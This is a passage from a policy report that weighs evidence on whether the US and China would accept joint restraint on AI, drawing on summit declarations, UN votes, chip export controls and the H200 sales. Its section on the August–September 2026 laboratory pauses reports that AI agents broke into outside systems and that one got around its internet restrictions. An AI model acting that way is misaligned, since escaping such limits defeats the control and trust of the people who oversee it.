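Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described but preferred not to publish it, perhaps to avoid questions about Chinese weapons. Or he may have said something general about human control, which Bessent then presented as a military commitment. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely. The White House included even the agreement on a name in its September fact sheet, so it would presumably have wanted a real military concession from China in writing. Beijing had been willing to publish the sentence about nuclear weapons in 2024. Trump's remark that he and Xi hadn't gone into definitions also supports the second explanation.

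If the understanding is real and strict, China's military would lose some speed by having to wait for a person to decide. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has tried to use AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do. Liao favours clear limits because commanders under pressure might otherwise come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The American armed forces want speed too, although their policy already requires human judgment over the use of force.

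Speed also distinguishes this promise from the nuclear one. A country that keeps people in charge while its rival's drones react in seconds may lose the battle, so it has a strong reason to fear exploited restraint (S). A government might gladly accept a strict rule if its rival kept it, and still automate if it expected the rival to cheat. Strict limits on battlefield AI could therefore test whether two governments are in a stag hunt, but the loose version cannot, because it permits practically everything either army wants to do.

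TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. An observer watching a drone strike can't tell whether a person approved it. A government could show its records afterward, but they would contain some of its most closely guarded military secrets, and it could forge them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries were also planning a memorandum on military communication in a crisis. That could help them discuss a suspicious attack, but it wouldn't show who or what had ordered it.

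### Whether the November session took place

The governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue by the end of November. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that they had confirmed it for 27 November and were negotiating the agenda and who would attend. No other report seems to give that date. Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the session only as due that month in a 24 November article for Caixin, a Chinese business publication. The article suggested the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

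By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the session had taken place or produced any result. The officials may have met without publicity, or they may have missed the deadline. The White House may also regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. A missed deadline would be weak evidence that either side had lost interest, because 27 November was the day after Thanksgiving and the two governments were in the middle of a tariff dispute.

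The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that He and Bessent lead it under the mechanism for economic and trade consultations, and that China's Commerce Ministry listed the agreement on AI among the results of the September trade round. The same round produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Beijing may have accepted the dialogue partly to get a better trade deal, or Washington may have offered tariff cuts partly to get the dialogue. The agreement therefore doesn't show how much the two governments value cooperation on AI for its own sake.

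Trump and Xi plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, their fourth meeting of the year, according to Sky News Arabia (2026). Neither government appears to have announced an AI agreement for the meeting. Trade will take up much of it. The two governments appear to have left the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce for this meeting, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. The truce expires on 10 January 2027. In late November, Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and China reserved the right to respond, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could stop with it, even if neither government has changed its mind about AI.

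## Signatures on summit declarations and votes at the United Nations

Since 2023, the United States and China have each had to decide more than a dozen times whether to sign an international declaration on AI or vote for a UN resolution about it. These decisions are better evidence than speeches and bilateral agreements in one respect, because several of the texts are similar enough for an observer to check whether a government's answer depended on what a text contained, who had written it, or which party held the White House. But none of the texts is legally binding, so a government that wants a unilateral lead (T) can sign as easily as one that prefers joint restraint (R).

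### Nine declarations

Governments have issued most of these declarations at two series of summits. One series began at Bletchley Park in England with a focus on AI safety and later turned to AI's economic benefits. The other, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers military uses of AI. In 2023 the United States also wrote its own declaration on military AI and invited other countries to endorse it.

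| Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Signed | Not in the group that issued it |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Military: Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Signed | Signed |
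| Military: US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not sign |
| Military: Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Military: Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The United States signed or wrote all six of the texts that appeared while Biden was president. Under Trump it has signed one of three, in New Delhi. The change of government therefore explains much of the American record, but not that signature.

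China has signed four of the nine, but one of the missing signatures wasn't a refusal. The leaders who met in Seoul in May 2024 represented ten countries and the European Union, according to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to their declaration. Most of the ten were American allies, and China was not in the group. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). That statement is better evidence of a refusal, because China took part in the ministers' session but didn't sign.

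### The same administration in Paris and New Delhi

The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement but endorsed the similar New Delhi Declaration a year later. The Paris signatories wanted AI to be "open," "inclusive" and "ethical," according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The New Delhi text also favours inclusive AI, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists "democratizing" the technology among the declaration's aims.

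The differences between the Paris and New Delhi declarations suggest what Washington objected to. The Paris signatories asked for stronger AI governance through a "global dialogue" and warned against "market concentration," which in AI mostly means the size of American companies. The New Delhi signatories stressed respect for national sovereignty, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that they made no concrete commitments and only pointed to voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capabilities. Washington may also have wanted to please its Indian hosts.

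Neither the Paris declaration nor the New Delhi declaration would have slowed anyone's AI development, so the refusal to sign in Paris and the signature in New Delhi aren't evidence for or against a preference for joint restraint.

### Who wrote the military texts

At the first REAIM summit, China signed the Dutch hosts' Call to Action but not the Political Declaration that the United States launched at the same event. Both texts call for governments to use military AI responsibly and to keep people accountable for it, so comparing China's responses comes close to isolating the effect of the sponsor. The simplest explanation is that Beijing didn't want to endorse an American text about weapons. But the American declaration was also more specific, for example about testing systems and being able to switch them off, so China may have disliked some of the contents too.

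At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, the United States also withheld its support. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that the summit's declaration was the first REAIM document without the support of either the United States or China. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed at first, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, though the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now lists 45. The 2024 summit's text had more than 60 endorsers.

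Signing the declaration would have required little of a government. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, robust testing, and training for operators. Governments would share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security." An army could follow all of these principles and still build the most capable weapons it could afford, and the testing and training would probably improve those weapons.

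The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at the summit that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible restrictions but didn't want to limit themselves while their adversaries carried on. However, a fear of holding back alone fits a stag hunt equally well.

### Votes in the General Assembly

UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations that governments can ignore. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on military resolutions before the full Assembly does. The vote column below gives the numbers for, against and abstaining, using the committee's figures for military resolutions.

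| Resolution | Vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for sustainable development, March 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Led | Co-sponsored |
| Help for poorer countries to build AI capacity, July 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Supported | Led |
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164–5–8 | For | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161–3–13 | For | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156–5–8 | Against | Abstained |
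| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | 163–5–9 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI, 2024 | 165–2–6 | For | For |
| Military AI, 2025 | 166–5–5 | Against | Did not oppose |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 115–8–44 | Against | Abstained |
| Members of the UN scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | 117–2–2 | Against | For |

In 2024 the United States and China each backed the other's UN resolution on AI, which shows that rivalry alone doesn't decide these votes. The American resolution promoted safe and trustworthy AI for development, and the Chinese one called on richer countries to help poorer ones catch up. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* quotes China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, calling the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" for governing AI. In the same remarks he asked Washington to drop its planned restrictions on investment in Chinese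 AI. The two governments could support both texts because neither had to give anything up, and each had its own reason to look helpful to developing countries.

A Russian text on civilian AI won much less support. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Like the Chinese resolution, it favoured wider access to AI for developing countries. It also opposed letting a few companies and states monopolise the technology, according to the Russian technology site CNews, which lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The Russian delegation said Western governments were using pretexts to resist those aims.

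Their stated objections were mostly about other things. The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive discussions there had begun, and Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. Countries often give procedural reasons for rejecting a text they dislike for other reasons, and Russia's sponsorship probably lost the draft some support because of the war in Ukraine. But Canada and Ireland have no lead in frontier AI to protect, so a wish to protect one can't explain all 57 votes.

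### What changed the American vote

The United States voted for the 2024 UN resolution on military AI and against its successor in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The two resolutions had the same topic and purpose, but the U.S. administration had changed between the votes. China voted for the 2024 resolution and did not oppose the 2025 one.

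Little was at stake in the vote on the 2025 resolution, which proposed a consultation. The UN held it over three days in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes this "informal exchange" as the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. The resolution would not have taken a weapon from any army, so the vote can't show how much the United States values any weapon.

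The vote on the scientific panel was even more lopsided. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 experts to assess AI's impacts and risks, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The Assembly had created the panel without a vote in August 2025, when Trump was already president. The panel has no power over any country's AI companies.

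Dislike of UN authority explains these votes better than the texts' content does. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A year later, according to CNews, an American representative told the Council that countries shouldn't shift responsibility for AI to international organisations.

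The United States also votes against many UN texts unrelated to AI. In the same November session as the Russian draft, the Second Committee approved a text on international trade by 134 votes to three. The United States voted against it, saying that parts of the subject belonged at the World Trade Organization. A text on sand and dust storms passed by 179 votes to three, and the United States refused to support it because it mentioned meetings held in Tehran.

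If a government would oppose a UN panel whatever it wanted from AI, its vote against the panel reveals very little about its ranking. Suppose an observer again starts with a 30% probability that the United States prefers joint restraint. Suppose too that 80% of governments which prefer joint restraint and share this administration's view of the UN would have voted no, and 90% of those which prefer the lead. The probability falls to

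$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.24}{0.87} \approx 28\%.$$

These percentages are also invented. The vote should still count slightly against a preference for joint restraint, because a government that wanted a joint slowdown would have some use for a shared assessment of the danger.

Trump's government seems to reject texts that might grow into international rules or institutions, wherever countries negotiate them, and to accept those that leave each country to do as it likes. This fits its record better than dislike of the UN alone, because neither the Paris statement nor the A Coruña text was a UN document. Trump took a similar position in Shenzhen in November 2026, when he ruled out "globalist regulation" a day before announcing guardrails with Xi. His government's record at summits and the UN is therefore weak evidence of whether he would accept a limit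 negotiated with China alone.

China's votes need the same caution. It usually supports civilian AI texts, which would give the UN more say and developing countries more technology. A country that is behind in AI would want both, whatever it planned to do with a lead. China also has more reason to vote yes when Washington is bound to vote no, because the United States then looks isolated and China doesn't have to carry anything out. CNews reports that at the Security Council in September 2026, China called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety, while Fu accused some major powers of trying to keep their technological superiority through monopoly. CNews doesn't mention which restrictions China itself would accept.

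### Human control of nuclear weapons under three sponsors

Human control of nuclear weapons is the best subject for telling whether governments respond to a text's content or to its sponsor, because the same idea came up three times within 15 months. In September 2024 the REAIM Blueprint called on governments to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it and China did not. Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in Lima that November. In late 2025 Mexico put a resolution on AI in nuclear command to the General Assembly, and the United States voted against it while China abstained.

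The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists Britain, France, Russia and the United States among the nine, and an earlier RSIS commentary (2026) lists China, India and Pakistan among those that abstained. No country that acknowledges having nuclear weapons is known to have voted for it.

The British and French votes make it unlikely that the United States voted as it did because Trump wanted to keep the option of automated launch. Both governments had already promised to keep people in control, and neither had a leader hostile to the UN, so they must have objected to something else in the resolution.

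Two passages in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) may explain a vote against it. The resolution begins by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons is an absolute guarantee against their use, a statement that states relying on those weapons rarely vote for. It also demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, whereas the two presidents had spoken only of the decision to fire. A government could agree that humans must make that decision and still oppose restrictions on the software that tracks incoming missiles.

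China's three answers also show that a single answer would be unreliable evidence of its position. In September 2024 it seemed that Beijing might refuse to accept human control of nuclear weapons, but two months later it agreed to it. China may have objected to one of the Blueprint's many other clauses, or it may have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington, from which it could hope for something in return.

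### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person's control. The resolutions on these weapons come closest, of anything in either table, to proposing limits on what a country may build, because their supporters hope they will lead to a treaty. The 2025 resolution asked governments to complete the elements of such an agreement "with a view to future negotiations," according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The 2026 resolution urged them to negotiate rules, and it passed the committee on 29 October with 163 votes in favour. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

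The United States had voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024. The change of president doesn't explain the whole reversal, because the texts became somewhat more demanding in later years. The American position on this subject also changed less than the vote did. Biden's government voted for more discussion but argued for voluntary standards and never wanted a binding treaty. In October 2026, Trump's government proposed a similar approach, a five-year process to draw up a non-binding instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many campaign groups wanted negotiations to take only one year.

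China has abstained every time. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China practises calculated ambiguity. It says it would favour a binding treaty once conditions are ripe, but doesn't say what those conditions are. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Such a ban would let every army have the weapons ready, and each would depend on the others not to use them first.

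China has also given a very narrow definition of the weapons it would ban. In a 2022 paper it called an autonomous weapon unacceptable if it was lethal, acted without any human control once started, couldn't be stopped, attacked indiscriminately and could learn to exceed what its makers expected. Few generals would want such a weapon, so a promise not to build it gives up about as little as the pledge on nuclear launch.

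In November 2026, the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva for a week to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed a rulebook, but the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. It attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. China could let those two countries take the blame without revealing whether it would have accepted binding rules.

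Even a clear refusal by either government to limit autonomous weapons could have several explanations. The government might want the lead in these weapons, or doubt that anyone could check whether a person had approved a drone's strike. The United States might also refuse a treaty because Russia is building the same weapons and using them in Ukraine. A refusal on drones would also be little evidence of whether either government would accept limits on training frontier AI models.

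### Whether any text limited capability

None of these declarations or resolutions called on a country to cap the capabilities of its AI models or stop training them, so neither the United States nor China has supported or rejected such a limit in these forums. Three of the texts come closer than the rest to calling for one.

The American resolution of March 2024 called on governments to stop using AI systems that couldn't comply with human rights law or that posed undue risks to human rights. Both countries accepted this loose limit, but it covers only the use of AI systems, and each government decides for itself which of its systems fall under it. The resolution didn't lead China to dismantle any of its AI surveillance.

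At Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made the much stronger promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu. Governments took on no such duty. In the Seoul Declaration, as published by the UK government, leaders only "note" the companies' commitments. Washington was thus content for companies to promise to stop in extreme cases, and Beijing at least let one of its own do so, but neither government committed to enforcing those promises.

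The Bletchley Declaration sets no limits on AI, but it may be the most relevant of these texts to how dangerous the two governments think AI is. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, affirms that countries should develop AI safely. It also warns that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm," whether deliberate or unintentional. China and the United States both signed this warning, which Trump now dismisses. But officials can agree that a catastrophe is possible without thinking it likely, and signing did not oblige them to do anything. Biden's government signed for the United States, so the signature is also weak evidence of what the present government believes.

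A much better test would be a resolution calling on every country to stop training models above a stated capability, with inspections to verify compliance. Any UN member could propose one. A Chinese yes would still be weak evidence if China was sure that the United States would vote no, and an American no might again reflect dislike of the UN. The most informative result would be a surprising vote, such as a yes from this American administration, or a Chinese no to a limit that American companies had reached and Chinese companies had not.

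### Countries that can't expect to win

Governments such as those of the United Kingdom, France, India and Canada give up less by supporting restraint, because they have little hope of winning a race for frontier AI. In the earlier example, where leading is worth 3.5, trailing 0.5 and joint restraint 3, the race is worth only about 0.53 to a government that gives itself a 1% chance of leading. It would therefore welcome a halt even if it ranked leading above joint restraint. Fortune reports that many people hoped the New Delhi summit would help such middle powers shape AI, so that its benefits don't all go to a handful of American and Chinese companies. Britain, France and Canada all endorsed the A Coruña principles, and in October 2026 France joined about 50 countries in calling human control over the use of force urgent. But some of these governments have been less supportive when they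 had something of their own to give up. Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons, voted against the resolution on nuclear command, and India, which also has them, abstained. India also voted against the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and is not on Spain's list for A Coruña, though it hosted a summit on civilian AI. These countries could still make joint restraint easier to reach by proposing terms that neither rival wants to be seen proposing, or by lending inspectors whom both might trust. But their support for restraint is very little evidence of what the United States and China would do.

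## What each government has paid for or given up

A government gives up almost nothing by voting at the United Nations, but keeping advanced chips from China costs American companies a lot of revenue. Before the export controls tightened, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had about 95% of China's advanced chip market, and China once provided 13% of its revenue, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, estimated that China's AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026. Presidents of both parties have been willing to give up much of that business. But giving it up shows whether a government prefers joint restraint or a unilateral lead only if a government with the opposite preference would have refused to do so.

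### Chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The stated aim was to make it harder for China to build advanced weapons, speed up its military decisions and commit human rights abuses (Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries*, 2022). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) strengthened the controls in October 2023. In December 2024 it added a third round, this one meant to keep China from learning to make such chips itself (Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*).

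The controls show that Washington will make sacrifices for a better position in a mutual race (P). They don't show whether it prefers joint restraint (R) to a unilateral lead (T), because they apply while both countries are racing. If Washington is in a stag hunt, it might have an extra reason to want controls, since they protect it if it holds back and China doesn't. In the earlier stag hunt table, exploited restraint (S) is worth 0, and a government should hold back only if it is more than two thirds sure that its rival will too. If chip controls raise S to 1, that threshold falls to one half. But controls also make racing more attractive, and if they raise P from 2 to 3 as well, the threshold returns to two thirds.

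Qian writes that several people in Washington defended stricter controls to her by saying that a larger lead would let the United States slow down more comfortably. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better." If the controls were meant only to make American restraint safer, some lead should be large enough.

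ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead, even with no agreement. It puts Chinese models about six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones. It also cites an estimate that the top American labs have 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. If the conclusion is right, fear of being overtaken is a poor reason to refuse to slow down. But officials may not believe the estimates, or may see no danger worth slowing down for.

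### Selling the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-tier chip, to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). BIS published the terms in January. The main ones, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), were that shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, an outside laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and the chips faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

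None of the listed conditions on these sales requires restraint in return, such as a limit on the models that buyers train with the chips, so the sales don't look like an attempt to arrange joint restraint. They also don't look like the policy of a government that cared only about its lead, which would have kept the chips at home. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Huang had lobbied for months on the grounds that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers, and an official who accepted that argument could support the sales as a way to preserve the American lead.

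Government revenue was probably a smaller motive than support for American industry. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Even if the tariff applied to all of them, Washington would have collected only $600 million. Nvidia stopped these shipments in November without saying why. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing its market (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

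### Closing the rental route

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could still rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. In mid-November 2026, BIS issued a rule against this practice. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

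The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also covers centres that train models for Chinese companies (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)). Shipments of advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need licences too, with some exceptions.

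Washington took a diplomatic risk by issuing the rule in the week of a summit. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The rule is therefore better evidence than any speech that parts of the American government care about staying ahead. But it is evidence only that they prefer a larger lead to a smaller one, not that they prefer a lead to joint restraint. The timing may also have had a domestic cause, because Huang had resigned days earlier amid spying allegations about a Chinese contact.

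Some of the administration may not have wanted the rule. BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign of a split between agencies. Bessent had disagreed openly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about chip restrictions, although he said after the summit that everyone was following Trump's instructions, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. Bessent's department leads the AI dialogue with Beijing and also directed the rule that cuts off China's access to rented chips. He may see no conflict, since he has said that safeguards have nothing to do with competition.

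The rule requires suppliers to find out who owns the customers of foreign data centres and to keep records of the checks. This could help an agreement, because two governments that agreed to limit training would need similar records of who was using large amounts of computing power. For now, Washington requires the checks only to find Chinese users, which is consistent with wanting the lead.

### Public money for chips, drones and science

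Both governments also spend directly on AI. The Pentagon requested about $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027, up from $225 million, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Congress may not approve the request, and the group works on drones and other uncrewed weapons rather than frontier models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research, told senators in May that the United States had a lead of six to 12 months over China, "and maybe we could extend it."

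In July the administration pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research, although overall federal funding for science is due to fall in 2027 (Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Together, the pledge and the expected decline suggest that the government puts AI ahead of other research, but not that it would keep spending on AI if China stopped.

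China set up a third national fund for its chip industry in May 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI in early 2025. A government would do this whether it wanted to overtake the United States or only to survive an expanding American embargo, which China has faced since 2022. The embargo makes Chinese spending on chips harder to interpret because it gives Beijing a defensive reason to spend, whatever it would do with a lead.

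### Why Beijing turned down chips it could buy

More surprisingly, Beijing has limited its own companies' access to Nvidia's H200 chips. In January 2026 it gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000. By May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had delivered nothing, partly because buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In August Beijing began admitting the chips case by case but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Together, those 600,000 chips have about 800 times the computing power at which the new American rule requires a licence.

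Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, so this policy deprives them of chips they need. Beijing wants to create demand for Chinese chips, and it reportedly fears that the H200s have hidden vulnerabilities. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* links that fear to the chips' route through American territory, which Washington required so that it could legally collect its 25%.

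A government that expected the race to be decided within a year or two would be very unlikely to leave 600,000 good chips in Hong Kong, so the decision supports Chan's view that Chinese leaders don't think a crisis is imminent. Beijing is giving up computing power now to have a secure supply later. A government planning to lead a long race could make the same trade, so the decision isn't a form of restraint. Beijing could also be holding out for better chips.

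Beijing is also considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. Chinese companies have won many foreign users by letting anyone download their models, so they would lose business under such limits. Like the American chip controls, the limits would be ambiguous evidence of whether a government prefers joint restraint or a unilateral lead.

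### Safety rules at home

Since August 2023, China has required any company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Complying takes time and money, and a government that cared only about speed would not require it. But many of the tests check for forbidden political content, and companies can train and use a powerful model internally without registering it. A Bulgarian report in Vesti.bg, based on Bloomberg's coverage, describes China's leaders as treating domestic regulation and the international race as entirely separate matters.

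The rules don't seem to slow companies much either. Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month that autumn, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, which cites Nikkei Asia.

The American equivalent is voluntary. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could look for national security risks (News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*). Both governments are therefore willing to give something up for safety. But each does so regardless of what the other does, and a safer model is also useful to a country that wants to win. Evidence about joint restraint would have to come from a government giving something up because its rival had done so too.

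### The laboratory pauses of August and September 2026

The closest thing to a natural experiment came when two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each stopped some of their training after their agents had broken into outside systems. OpenAI said it paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after another agent got around its internet restrictions.

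A search for official Chinese reactions to the pauses found no order from Beijing for Chinese companies to slow down or speed up. An order to slow down as well would have been striking evidence for a stag hunt, while an order to speed up because the Americans had stopped would have suggested a prisoner's dilemma. The search found only replies to Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. China Daily described his call as an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance," but also said that the two countries should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

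Chinese companies didn't stop, but their run of releases had begun before the pauses, so the 16 models in a month are weak evidence that the companies were exploiting the pauses. The Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’* (2026) had counted five major Chinese models in eight weeks by 5 August. Companies also need months to develop a model, so most of those they released that autumn must have been under way before OpenAI paused anything. Some Chinese researchers objected to slowing down at all. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote that people who already have resources can accept a pause but those still building a career cannot (Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo* (2026)). He was objecting to a halt that would freeze the existing gap, so his objection is little evidence of how he would view one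 on better terms.

Washington appears neither to have asked other American companies to join OpenAI's pause nor to have pressed OpenAI to resume. By early August, the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures (Tucker 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). But a week earlier, Trump had told reporters that he didn't want restrictions that would make the United States "second to China." When the White House unveiled its Accord with AI companies at the end of September, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

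As far as the public record shows, both governments ignored the pauses, as one would expect whether they preferred joint restraint or a unilateral lead. A Chinese leader who preferred joint restraint would have seen two companies stop part of their work while their American competitors carried on and the American president refused to slow down. He couldn't have verified the pauses, and he had no reason to think they would last, since the companies had stopped to fix their safeguards. He would therefore have kept racing, as would a leader who wanted a unilateral lead.

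The pauses were also too short to give Beijing much to exploit, since two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month gap. Observers might have misread the result of a longer American pause. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies learn so much from American models that holding back new ones for six months could deprive Chinese labs of about six months of learning material. Chinese progress might therefore slow after an American pause even if Beijing was trying to exploit it.

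### Paying to be able to check

Governments that wanted joint restraint would eventually need ways to verify it, and could start paying for them before they had an agreement. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) urges Washington to speed up work on verification technology. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) describes how to turn governance goals into claims that another country could check. Its authors include American and Chinese scholars. The paper discusses verification through oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure. These methods vary in maturity, and the paper calls for more research, testing and engagement with public authorities.

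Two searches of news coverage for government spending on such verification found no programme in either country. This is weak evidence, because a small research grant or a classified project might never make the news. The closest result to official American work was *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper on the website of Sandia National Laboratories, which the US government funds. It recommends talks on military AI and putting AI at the top of the agenda for a summit between Trump and Xi, but publishing such recommendations costs very little.

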